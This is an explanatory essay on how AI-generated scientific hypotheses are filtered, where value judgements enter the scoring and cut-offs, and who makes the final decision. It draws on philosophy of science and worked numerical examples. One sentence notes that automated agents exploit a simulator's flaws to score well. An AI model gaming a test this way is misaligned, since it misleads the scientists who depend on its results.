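# Filtering machine-generated hypotheses by human values, and who makes the final judgement

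## Why does anyone need a machine to filter hypotheses?

A hypothesis is a claim precise enough that evidence could show it to be wrong. For example, a researcher might hypothesize that a certain protein drives a certain cancer, or that an old blood-pressure drug would slow a kidney disease. Until recently, people thought up nearly all hypotheses, but software now produces large numbers of them too. A *hypothesis generator* is a system that proposes candidate explanations, mechanisms or interventions for somebody to test. Most current ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

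A generator can produce more hypotheses than anyone has time to read, so a second system may screen them before they reach the scientist. This *filter* scores and ranks the hypotheses and discards those below a cut-off. The rest form the *shortlist*, which is normally all that a person sees.

Any such ranking favours some aims over others. Whether a hypothesis is probably true depends on evidence, while a *value judgement* is about what is worth having, risking or avoiding, such as whether a cure for a rare disease matters more than a small improvement for a common one, or how much danger a trial may pose to patients. Filtering by human values means building these judgements into the scoring, so that the shortlist contains hypotheses people would want to pursue. The *final judgement* is a person's decision on which hypotheses to test, believe or act on. The harder question is how much of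 that decision is left to the person when a machine has already picked the options.

### Cheap to propose, slow to test

The philosopher Karl Popper held that science advances by conjectures and refutations. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay that draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, applies this idea to AI. Conjectures are now abundant and fairly cheap to produce, but refuting them is still slow and costly because it takes laboratories, patients and institutions. The essay calls this the "validation bottleneck", where validation means finding out whether an idea holds up.

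*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, cites an estimate of about $2.6 billion for bringing one new drug to market, a process that can take a decade. Adjusted for inflation, the cost of developing a drug has roughly doubled every nine years, despite better computational drug design. Some tests have become much cheaper, and the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude. But there is no guarantee that the cost of testing will fall as fast as the cost of generating hypotheses.

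More money would not remove all of the delay either. Testing a treatment for a chronic disease takes years of follow-up, and testing a drought-resistant crop takes one or more growing seasons in different climates. Trials also need volunteers, who are limited in number. Tomašev and colleagues add that more personalised treatments could make recruitment harder, since each suits fewer patients.

Testing hypotheses on existing records or in simulations does not replace laboratory experiments. Records show correlations under past conditions, which is weaker than showing causation. Simulations simplify reality, and automated agents are good at exploiting a simulator's flaws to score well. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using both to filter hypotheses before the real experiment.

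Automated laboratories aim to test more hypotheses rather than filter them. Google DeepMind and the biotechnology companies Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are investing in them, though DeepMind concedes in its essay that they suit only some fields, are expensive and are at an early stage. Automation also doesn't make cells grow faster. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that automation currently covers "mostly some chemistry experiments" and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

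Hall's article also reports the closest thing to a measurement of the backlog, a 2026 survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had shifted over the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said that their stock of untested hypotheses had grown. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) adds that the respondents worked in the US and the UK and reported saving about seven hours a week by using AI. Of those who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of it verifying the AI's output.

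These figures deserve some caution. They are self-reports from online panels, which may contain too many heavy users of AI, and a majority did not report a growing backlog. Google also sells the tools in question. Outside the company, Cory-Wright, at Imperial College London, likewise argues in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that the constraint has moved from generating ideas to verifying and filtering them, but he presents no new data. The direction of the change seems well supported, but there is much less support for its size.

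Reading a hypothesis carefully is easier than testing it but can't replace testing, because a hypothesis's quality is only partly visible on the page. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools across the whole research process, cites work by Si and colleagues in which AI-generated ideas lost more of their promise than human ideas did once researchers carried them out.

### Mathematics, where a machine can do the checking

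Mathematics is a good field in which to examine whether faster testing will make filters unnecessary. An AI system can write a proof in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step, so refuting a conjecture takes almost as little effort as making one. For mathematics that nobody can yet express formally, Google DeepMind has built Aletheia, which pairs a proof generator with a verifier that works in ordinary language and sends flawed proofs back for revision. In February 2026, mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems for the First Proof challenge. Aletheia solved six within the week allowed, the best result.

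The overload persists. Some mathematicians already complain that AI-generated proofs are long and hard to follow. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion", with results arriving faster than people can review them. His colleague Alex Davies can imagine machines making the discoveries, leaving mathematicians to understand them and decide which questions to pursue next.

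Both men build these systems and are talking about the future, but the point does not depend on their forecast. Lean can certify that a proof is correct, but somebody still has to decide whether the theorem is interesting and which of a thousand correct theorems a mathematician should spend the week on.

The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* points out that laboratory science has no equivalent of formal proof checking. Experimenters have statistics, randomised experiments and preregistration (publishing the planned analysis before seeing the result), but they do not always use them. The article warns that thousands of AI agents analysing one open dataset could p-hack on an industrial scale, trying analyses until one passes a significance test by luck.

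### A laboratory with 10,000 hypotheses

Suppose a laboratory that studies a kidney disease has used a machine to generate 10,000 hypotheses about what causes the disease and what might slow it. The staff have time to read 50 of them and money to test 5.

A reviewer who spends three minutes on each hypothesis has time to read a paragraph and think about it briefly, but not to look up a reference. At that rate, reading all 10,000 would take one person 500 hours, or twelve and a half weeks of full-time work, while reading 50 would take two and a half hours. Testing all 10,000 at the same cost per test would take 2,000 times the laboratory's budget.

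A quick statistical check against existing data would not shorten the list enough. Even if all 10,000 hypotheses were false, about 500 would still pass a test at the usual 5% significance level by chance, ten times as many as the staff have time to read.

They could also pick 50 at random. If 100 of the 10,000 are both true and worth having, a random 50 will contain 0.5 of these on average, and about 60% of the time it will contain none. A filter does not need to be very good to do better than random selection.

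The drawback is that the filter makes almost all of the rejections. A filter that passes 50 of 10,000 hypotheses discards 9,950 of them, or 99.5%, before any person looks. The scientist then reads the shortlist and rejects another 45, so a person has made only 45 of the 9,995 rejections.

Asking the generator for only 50 hypotheses would change little, because the generator would then make the selection and the laboratory would not even have a list of the rejected hypotheses. Something similar already happens on a smaller scale. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), which retells a report in *Nature*, describes a case involving MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, gave the problem to Co-Scientist, Google's system for generating and ranking hypotheses. Overnight, it produced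 108 strategies and discarded 107.

### Three questions that a filter can answer

A score of 0.8 for a hypothesis is useless unless the reader knows what it measures. It could measure at least three things: whether the hypothesis is likely to be true, whether it is worth testing, or whether anyone may act on it. The answers can easily differ. A hypothesis with a 5% chance of being true can be well worth testing if the test takes a day and success would mean a treatment. One with a 95% chance may not be worth testing if everyone in the field already believes it. And 95% may be far too low to justify giving patients a drug if the remaining 5% includes the possibility that it kills them.

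*Likely to be true* is the narrowest of the three. It concerns how well the claim fits the evidence and what the field already knows. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), the instructions for a model that judges hypotheses list this criterion as probability, separate from novelty and feasibility. Feasibility covers whether anyone could measure and test the hypothesis.

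*Worth testing* covers much more. Tomašev and colleagues propose comparing competing hypotheses on how much a test would teach, their value to society, their cost and their feasibility. Some hypotheses fail because there is no way to test them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, identifies a class of generated hypotheses that read as scientific but imply no experiment. Others fail because the person asking lacks the time or money to pursue them. Some weeks after her first run, Pertl gave Co-Scientist the same request but added the time and budget limits of a doctorate, and according to Infobae it returned no viable hypothesis. That is one anecdote, and such systems can answer the same request differently on different days. But the added limits could explain the change even though the biology was the same, since a strategy that suits a company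 with a hundred chemists may be hopeless for one student with three years left.

A laboratory needs a filter most when it has more hypotheses than it can test. Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Co-Scientist at Google, told Research & Development World that the constraint on research is beginning to shift from running experiments to choosing which ones to run.

*May it be acted on* is the last question to be answered and requires the most evidence. ScienceAlert's *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* reports that Thomas Burger, a computational biologist at Grenoble Alpes University, distinguishes between using AI to screen drug candidates for the laboratory and using AI-generated data in place of measurements. A screening mistake can lose a drug that would have worked or waste money on one that won't, but whatever passes the screen must still be tested in an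 experiment. Replacing measurements is more dangerous because an error then becomes part of the evidence. A shortlist belongs to the safer case only as long as people treat it as a list of things to test, because a reader who takes rank 1 to mean "established" is treating the AI's output as evidence.

Research funders, doctors and intelligence analysts, like laboratories, have more candidates than they have time to check. Funders receive a growing number of applications that scientists have written with AI, and they can no longer judge much about the quality of an idea from polished prose. According to Google DeepMind's essay, the UK's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants. A doctor whose software lists twenty possible diagnoses can order only a few tests, and an intelligence analyst can follow up only a few of the explanations that a program offers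 for an odd pattern of events. They all face the same three questions, usually with less time to answer them than a laboratory has.

### Wiener's warning

The worry about handing such choices to a machine dates back to at least December 1959, when Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), set it out in a lecture. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), the text published in *Science* the following May, takes its main example from programs that played checkers. These programs scored each possible move by weighting factors such as the value of pieces and their mobility, then played the move with the highest total. The better programs adjusted the weights by studying past games, and after ten to twenty hours of play they could beat the people who had programmed them. A program that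 scored hypotheses instead of moves in this way would be close to a hypothesis filter.

Wiener argued that people can in principle criticise a machine's work, but if it works much faster than they do, the criticism may come too late to matter. He also argued that because a person and a machine are so foreign to each other, their pursuit of a common aim will have disappointing results if the person has conveyed that aim incompletely. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt making unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine that is too fast and irreversible to interrupt should be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

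Researchers still quote the sentence, and Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) open *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* with it. Pertl's experiment is a small modern example. Before the overnight run, she and a colleague spent almost an hour correcting Co-Scientist's interpretation of their question, which treated the protein clusters they wanted to attack as the drug. Infobae notes that without this correction, all 108 strategies would have addressed a problem that did not exist.

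The scientist with the shortlist has full power to overrule the filter, but she has seen nothing of the 9,950 discarded hypotheses that might give her a reason to. One might object that the filter is still nothing like a runaway factory, because the discarded hypotheses are on a disk and the laboratory can stop, change or rerun the filter whenever it likes. Wiener answered this objection by comparison with locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles may be sound but send back no signal of where the limbs are, so the patient falls over despite having the strength to stand.

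## Where do values enter when a hypothesis is ranked or discarded?

Wiener's factory owner went wrong when he told the machine what to aim for. In a hypothesis filter, the aim is a score and a cut-off, and neither obviously involves values. Its builder could claim that the filter only estimates how likely each hypothesis is to be true, which is a matter of evidence. Philosophers of science argued over much the same claim about human scientists in the 1950s.

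Hardly anyone denied that values influence which problems scientists choose and what society does with the results. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas describes how philosophers responded to the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s by separating the context of discovery from the context of justification, where only reason and evidence were supposed to count. The dispute was about justification, particularly what a scientist does when accepting a hypothesis.

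### How sure is sure enough?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premises that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job and that no evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must have decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we would settle for weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

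Rudner argues that choosing a significance level involves the same decision, since nothing in statistics makes the usual 5% the right figure. He also asks how sure the Manhattan Project scientists needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they did not demand a higher probability.

*Inductive risk* is the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, traces the term to the philosopher Carl Hempel, who pointed out in 1965 that a rule for accepting hypotheses has four possible outcomes. Two are correct decisions. The others are a *false acceptance*, which for a filter means keeping a hypothesis that is false or worthless, and a *false rejection*, which means discarding one that is true and worth having. Hempel held that nobody can judge such a rule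 without first deciding how good or bad each outcome would be.

### From costs to a cut-off

Simple algebra turns judgements of how bad each error would be into a cut-off, using the Bayes criterion, under which the rational choice is the one with the highest expected value. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) illustrates the criterion with someone deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. She thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and skating would be as good as a soaking would be bad. Skating therefore scores 4 − 1 = 3 and staying on the bank scores 0, so she should skate.

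For a filter, let *p* be the probability that a hypothesis is true and worth having. A false acceptance costs *A*, a false rejection costs *R*, and a correct decision costs nothing. Keeping the hypothesis has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*, because it is a mistake only if the hypothesis is bad. Discarding it has an expected cost of *p* × *R*. Keeping is the cheaper choice when *p* × *R* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *A*, which rearranges to:

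*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

Suppose the laboratory with the 10,000 kidney hypotheses thinks that missing a good hypothesis would be 20 times as bad as wasting a test. The cut-off is then 1/21, or about 0.048. If missing a good hypothesis is only 4 times as bad, the cut-off rises to 1/5, or 0.2. The laboratory would keep a hypothesis with a probability of 0.1 in the first case and discard it in the second, although the evidence is the same.

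The formula assigns no cost to a correct decision, although the laboratory pays for a test whether or not the hypothesis is true. The formula includes that expense if *R* is the benefit left after paying for the test. If a test costs 1 and a discovery is worth 21, *R* is 20.

The cut-off depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so the staff do not have to put a price on a human life or a kidney. They do need to say how many wasted tests they would accept to avoid missing one good hypothesis. For Rudner's drug, the same formula gives a very different cut-off of 0.999 if wrongly declaring the drug safe would be 999 times as bad as wrongly holding it back.

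The formula also assumes that *p* exists. Jeffrey notes that the leading school of statisticians at the time held that there are often no reasonable grounds for assigning a probability to a hypothesis. One of them, Abraham Wald, proposed the minimax rule, which avoids the problem by choosing the option with the least bad worst case. This rule would be useless for a filter, which needs at least rough probabilities. The worst outcome of keeping a hypothesis is *A* and the worst outcome of discarding it is *R*, so whenever *R* is larger the laboratory would keep all 10,000.

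### When there is only room for five

The cut-off works well if the laboratory can test every hypothesis that passes. Suppose instead that 1,500 of the 10,000 hypotheses have a probability above 0.048 and 400 have one above 0.2. Even 400 is far more than the staff can read, and they can run only five tests. The loss from a false acceptance then includes any better hypothesis that goes untested as a result. Because that loss depends on the rest of the list, no one can fix it in advance. The staff therefore need to rank the hypotheses, not just apply a cut-off.

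Suppose one hypothesis has a probability of 0.5 and would bring a benefit of 2 if true, perhaps a slightly better dose of an existing drug. Another has a probability of 0.05 but would bring a benefit of 40, perhaps a way to stop the disease. A filter that ranks by probability puts the first hypothesis ahead. Ranking by expected benefit, which is probability times benefit, puts the second ahead, because it scores 0.05 × 40 = 2 and the first scores 0.5 × 2 = 1.

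The ranking depends heavily on the figure of 40. If the staff valued stopping the disease at 20, the two hypotheses would tie, and at any lower value the safer one would rank higher. No experiment could settle whether the right number is 20 or 40, because that is a value judgement. The probability matters just as much. If the second hypothesis had a probability of 0.02, its expected benefit would be 0.8 and it would rank below the safer one. Few people or machines can reliably tell a 5% chance from a 2% one.

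Expected benefit is not the only sensible rule either, because it leaves out how much risk to take, which is another value judgement. If the laboratory spends all five tests on independent hypotheses of the second kind, its expected benefit is 10, against 5 for the first kind. But there is a 77% chance that all five will fail, compared with about 3% for the first kind. A large drug company can accept that risk, while a small laboratory that needs a result to renew its grant might not.

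Ranking hypotheses by probability alone involves a value judgement, even if the builder does it to stay neutral. It gives the same order as ranking by expected benefit with every benefit set to the same number. This treats a better dose and a cure as equally valuable, which almost nobody would defend.

### Leaving the decision to someone else

Jeffrey agrees that accepting a hypothesis involves values, and concludes that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. He argues that their job is to assign probabilities, and that the people who have to act on a hypothesis should decide whether its probability is high enough for their purposes.

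Jeffrey's main example is a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample make it probable that the batch contains no active virus. A doctor wants to know whether to give the vaccine to children, and a vet whether to give it to pet monkeys. The probability could well be high enough for the monkeys and too low for the children, so a scientist who only accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the batch is free of active virus must give one of them the wrong answer. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would be wrong for every less demanding use. If the scientist reports the probability, the doctor and the vet can each weigh it against what they stand to lose. For a scientific law, with countless possible uses, Jeffrey thinks it makes no sense to speak of *the* harm of accepting it by mistake.

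Rudner had anticipated this move. He argued that to say a hypothesis has probability *p* is to accept another hypothesis, that its probability is *p*, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replies that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but he counts the objection among the weightiest against his view. He also admits that his view doesn't appear to match scientific practice, since textbooks on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

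The objection seems weaker than he allowed. A scientist can report a probability as her best estimate, say how uncertain it is and stop there, without treating the estimate as established fact. The division of labour works for a single vaccine and two people who want to use it.

It is hard to apply to 10,000 hypotheses. The doctor had one number to consider, but the laboratory's staff would need nearly 14 hours just to look at each probability for five seconds. The numbers alone would not help them, because what they stand to lose by missing a hypothesis depends on what it claims. A person or a program therefore has to shorten the list before they see it. Hiding every hypothesis with a probability below 0.2 amounts to treating a missed discovery as four times as bad as a wasted test, whether or not anyone chose that ratio.

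In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele reaches a similar conclusion about experts who advise policymakers. Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends its conclusion, partly by looking at the form in which scientists must communicate their results. A shortlist is a particularly restrictive form because each hypothesis is either on it or not. If hypotheses with probabilities of 0.19 and 0.001 are both left off, the reader can't see that one was much more probable than the other.

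A good reply on Jeffrey's behalf is that the staff can state how good or bad each outcome would be and leave the arithmetic to the machine. If they decide that a missed discovery is 20 times as bad as a wasted test, a program that applies a cut-off of 0.048 adds no values of its own. The program could also show them how much the list changes at a ratio of 4 or 50.

This reply refutes the claim that the machine must make the value judgement, but the staff must supply more than two numbers. They cannot state a benefit for each of 10,000 hypotheses without reading them, so they have to give general rules, for example that stopping the disease is worth 20 times as much as improving a dose. The machine must then decide which rule applies to each hypothesis, such as whether a drug that delays dialysis by ten years counts as stopping the disease or as an improvement. A mistake here can remove a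 hypothesis from the shortlist, just as a mistake about its probability can, and the staff will not see it happen.

### A machine that only answers questions

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, and his colleagues make a proposal close to Jeffrey's. They describe a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities, taking into account that several theories may fit the data. The system would have no goals of its own. The main purpose is safety, since an AI that pursues goals might pursue harmful ones. But the division of labour is nearly the same as Jeffrey's, with the machine supplying probabilities and people deciding what to do about them.

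Such a system would fit Jeffrey's description of the scientist very well for a single question. With 10,000 hypotheses, the laboratory would still need a rule for choosing 50 of them, as it would with any other source of probabilities. If people supply that rule, the system can remain free of goals, but the filter as a whole still reflects those people's goals.

Bengio and colleagues also propose using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for a second AI that does act. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that probability is too high. The threshold is a cut-off of the kind derived above, and it depends on how the harm compares with the loss from blocking something useful. Someone also has to decide what counts as harm. The proposal keeps these decisions separate from any motives of the machine's own, which is valuable, but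 someone still has to make them.

### Are the probabilities themselves neutral?

Douglas argues that scientists take inductive risks long before they accept or reject a hypothesis, when they choose a method, describe the data and interpret them. On this view, the account so far, in which values enter only after scientists have used the evidence to assign a probability, is too simple.

Her example is research on whether dioxin, a toxic industrial pollutant, causes cancer. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they dosed rats for two years and then examined their livers under a microscope. Regulators relied heavily on the results. A pathologist re-examined the female rats' slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and a team of seven pathologists did so again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The table shows how many female rats were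 judged to have liver tumours, benign or malignant, in each reading.

| Daily dose (nanograms per kg of body weight) | 1978 reading | 1980 reading | 1990 reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control group) | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

At a dose of 10 nanograms, the 1980 reading found three times as many rats with tumours as the 1990 reading of the same slides. The seven experts who did the 1990 reading disagreed on some cases and settled them by majority vote. Calling every borderline growth harmless will make dioxin look safer than it may be, which puts the public at risk, while calling every one cancerous may impose needless costs on industry. Douglas concludes that a pathologist who can foresee these consequences has to consider them.

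Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists would help only partly. Most of the borderline cases were at the two higher doses, where the livers also showed signs of poisoning that an expert would recognise.

Interpreting the results also leaves room for judgement. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than the control group, which could mean there is a safe dose. It could also mean the study was too small, since a group of 50 rats can't reveal a 1% increase in cancer. According to Douglas, countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not. Larger studies would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost around $3 million.

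She argues that values may affect how much evidence scientists demand, which she calls an indirect role, but that wanting a hypothesis to be true is never evidence for it. Not every field faces the problem. For example, it is hard to see who would be harmed if a physicist made a mistake about the coherence of atom beams.

Some value judgements are therefore in a filter's data before it calculates anything. A program that estimates from published papers whether a pollutant damages kidneys relies on many decisions like those the pathologists made. Its builders make more value judgements when they decide how to treat a small study, a failed replication or a result that appears only in an abstract. Each choice makes false positives more likely and false negatives less likely, or the reverse.

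One answer is to report the uncertainty instead of resolving it. A pathologist could count all the borderline cases as cancerous, then none of them, and publish both totals. The philosopher Gregor Betz defends value-free science along these lines in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). He argues that scientists can avoid contestable decisions by hedging their claims until they are beyond reasonable doubt. If the claim that dioxin causes cancer at a given dose is open to dispute, for example, they could instead report that between 9 and 27 of the 50 rats had tumours, depending on who examined the slides.

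Betz's answer is attractive for a scientific report, where the author can add as many qualifications as necessary, but it helps a filter much less. Even if the laboratory asks for a range for each hypothesis, the filter must still keep or drop a hypothesis whose range runs from 0.02 to 0.3 when the cut-off is 0.048. Keeping every doubtful case leads to more false acceptances, while dropping them leads to more false rejections, and the shortlist's 50 places are too few to keep them all.

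### Are scientific aims enough?

Perhaps scientists can accept hypotheses without bringing in ethics. Levi (1962), in *On the Seriousness of Mistakes*, disputes that accepting a hypothesis always means acting on it for some practical purpose. If a scientist can accept one simply as a belief, the practical consequences of a mistake need not matter. Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, explains that Levi also rejected Jeffrey's solution, because he thought that scientists do accept hypotheses. They need some minimum probability to do so, but the rules of scientific inference could set it without relying on the scientist's moral views.

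Audi largely agrees, writing that "one may embrace before one is ready to trust." In the drug example, a scientist may believe that the drug is not toxic while also believing that the evidence barely justifies that belief. She can then consistently oppose giving it to the public, though she might take it herself if her life depended on it.

The values that Levi had in mind, such as simplicity and explanatory power, later became known as *epistemic values*, meaning qualities that make a theory good as knowledge rather than good for people. Boge, in *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, gives the classic list, which the historian Thomas Kuhn drew up in 1977:

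- accuracy
- consistency
- scope, or how much the theory covers
- simplicity
- fruitfulness, or how much new research it leads to

A filter could use this list without asking whom a discovery would help. But the items often conflict, and somebody has to weigh them. The most accurate model may be very complicated, and a theory with wide scope may be vague about any particular case. As Boge reports, Douglas (2009) counted only internal consistency and accurate prediction as requirements for any scientific work in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*. She regarded simplicity, scope and fruitfulness as aids to thinking. A filter that ranks a hypothesis lower for being complicated may therefore be using a criterion that has little to do with whether the hypothesis is true.

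Levi's distinction is convincing for beliefs, but filtering hypotheses does not require believing anything about them. A scientist who finds the evidence inconclusive can suspend judgement, whereas a hypothesis that misses the shortlist goes untested, whatever anyone believes about it. The lottery paradox, which Audi mentions, illustrates the difference. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Anyone who accepts whatever is at least 99.9% probable would have to accept that every ticket will lose, while knowing that one will win. Similarly, a laboratory may have good reason to discard each of 9,950 hypotheses but no reason to believe that they are all false.

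### Worth pursuing

Discarding a hypothesis is therefore better understood as a decision not to pursue it. In the late nineteenth century, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated such decisions as a subject of their own, which he called the "economy of research". He argued that an investigator choosing which hypothesis to test first should consider the cost of the test and its bearing on other questions, as well as how likely the hypothesis is. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. He argued that it can be rational to work on a young theory that is solving problems quickly while still accepting an older rival that has solved more overall.

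Jeffrey's paper includes an extreme case based on Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates argues that it is better to inquire than to assume that inquiry is useless, even though he isn't sure that inquiry can succeed. For amusement, as he says, Jeffrey gives the knowledge that might result a value of 1,000 and calculates that inquiry is rational even if the chance of success is only 0.001. It can be reasonable to spend an afternoon investigating a claim with a probability of 0.001, even though nobody should believe it.

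Much of the disagreement in the 1950s debate does not apply to filters. Rudner's opponents accepted that values guide the choice of problems and objected only to using them to judge the answers. Picking 50 hypotheses to read is a choice of problems, so even a strict defender of value-free science can accept a ranking that reflects what people care about. Such a defender should still insist that benefit and probability be judged separately. The hope of a cure may raise a hypothesis's benefit score but must never raise its probability. A reader can check this if the filter reports both numbers. With only a combined score, the reader can't tell whether a hypothesis ranks high because the evidence is good or because success would be very valuable.

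Machines have long taken part in both judgements. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam, a robot scientist that he and his colleagues built to study yeast genes. Adam revised the probabilities of rival hypotheses as results came in, much as Jeffrey recommended, and chose experiments that would discriminate between them. This aim is epistemic, and it suited Adam because people had already decided that yeast genes were worth studying. King is enthusiastic about automating science, but he thinks human scientists are still better than machines at identifying questions that are important and not merely tractable.

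### When the score leaves out the real aim

A filter's aims can be wrong even if they are purely scientific. In AI safety, "value alignment" is the problem of giving a machine objectives that match human values. Boge argues that research has a parallel *epistemic alignment problem*, which is to make a machine-learning system's objectives match the ultimate aim of the research. That aim could be truth, knowledge or understanding. He calls these *final* values because scientists want them for their own sake. Simplicity and predictive accuracy are *instrumental* values, which matter because they tend to lead to the final ones.

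Misalignment comes in two levels. At level one, researchers knowingly set aside the final value and have the machine pursue an instrumental one. Boge's example is AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Biologists who study protein folding also want to know which forces produce the structure and how a protein folds so quickly. But AlphaFold2's training objective mainly measures how far the predicted atoms are from their true positions, and no part of it rewards getting the mechanism right. As a result, its predictions are excellent but explain little about folding.

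Boge does not find this very worrying. The predictions are knowledge in their own right, and predicting structure was a recognised part of the folding problem. There is some evidence that AlphaFold2 has picked up information relevant to the mechanism without being trained to, although extracting it could be very difficult. This may not be misalignment at all, since the objective fits the research question "what shape is this protein?" well and falls short only if the question is "why does it fold?". Similarly, nobody can say whether a filter's score is the right one until the laboratory has decided what it wants to find out.

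At level two, the objective misses the final value and nobody notices. Particle physicists have used autoencoders, neural networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, to search for signs of unknown physics. An autoencoder trained on familiar images should reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly, so a poor reconstruction suggests something new. Early results looked promising. Then, as Boge recounts, Finke and colleagues (2021) swapped the two kinds of simulated data, training the network on the former anomalies, and it failed to detect the images that had previously been normal. The training objective had rewarded the network for reconstructing bright pixels correctly. The supposed anomalies were more complex images with more bright pixels, and a network that had learned to reconstruct them could reconstruct the simpler images too.

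The kidney laboratory could make either mistake. If the staff want to know what causes the disease but have the filter rank hypotheses by how well they predict which patients will get worse, they have knowingly chosen prediction over explanation. It is worse if they believe the filter ranks by importance when it ranks hypotheses higher for resembling well-known papers, a risk with any score learned from people's past choices. All 50 hypotheses on the shortlist might still look sensible, and some might pass their tests, but a swap like the one Finke and colleagues tried could expose the problem. The staff could rewrite a trivial hypothesis in the style of a famous paper, rewrite an important one plainly and clumsily, and see which the filter ranks higher.

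## How can a person state values for a ranking system to apply?

The kidney laboratory's staff cannot put a benefit on each of 10,000 hypotheses, but they can write general instructions for a filter to apply. Language models follow ordinary English, so the staff don't need to program anything. Their instructions can take four forms:

- A *criterion* names a quality that matters, such as novelty or low cost.
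- A *weight* sets how much one criterion counts compared with the others.
- A *hard constraint* is a condition that every hypothesis must meet, whatever its other merits.
- A *rubric* describes what earns a high, middling or low score on a criterion.

A list of criteria alone leaves most of the decision open. Two reviewers given the list "benefit, plausibility, safety" could rank the same hypotheses in opposite orders if one cares more about benefit and the other about safety. Weights and constraints both narrow the possible rankings, but in very different ways.

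### Why a heavy weight is not a constraint

Suppose the filter scores each hypothesis from 0 to 10 on three criteria, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Hypothesis A is a compound that might stop the kidney disease but would probably poison the liver. Hypothesis B is a modest change to an existing drug.

| | Benefit (weight 5) | Plausibility (weight 3) | Safety (weight 2) | Total out of 100 |
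|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 10 | 8 | 0 | 74 |
| Hypothesis B | 6 | 6 | 9 | 66 |

Hypothesis A ranks first despite having the worst possible safety score, because a weighted sum lets a strength on one criterion offset a weakness on another at a fixed rate. With these weights, two extra points of benefit make up for five lost points of safety.

If the staff raised the weight on safety to 3, B would win by 75 to 74. But a compound just as dangerous as A with a plausibility of 9 would score 77 and still beat B. The weight on safety would have to exceed 80 for one point of safety to always outweigh benefit and plausibility, which together can contribute up to 80 points. Safety would then decide every comparison in which the safety scores differed, even between two sufficiently safe hypotheses that scored 9 and 10 on safety.

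A constraint avoids this. If the staff set the filter to discard any hypothesis with a safety score below 5, it discards A, however great A's benefit. Safety has no further effect on the order of the remaining hypotheses unless the staff also give it a weight.

A cutoff of 5 removes a hypothesis that scores 4 and keeps one that scores 5, although the same model might swap those scores if it ran again. Several constraints can also exclude every hypothesis when combined, even if each is reasonable on its own. This may have happened when Pertl added the limits of a doctorate to her request.

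Adding scores can also give a high rank to a hypothesis that is almost certainly false. One with 10 for benefit, 10 for safety and 0 for plausibility would total 70 and rank above B. Expected benefit avoids this problem because it multiplies benefit by probability, so a hypothesis with zero probability scores zero. A weighted sum suits qualities that can stand in for one another, such as saving money and saving time, but it suits truth and usefulness badly because a hypothesis needs both.

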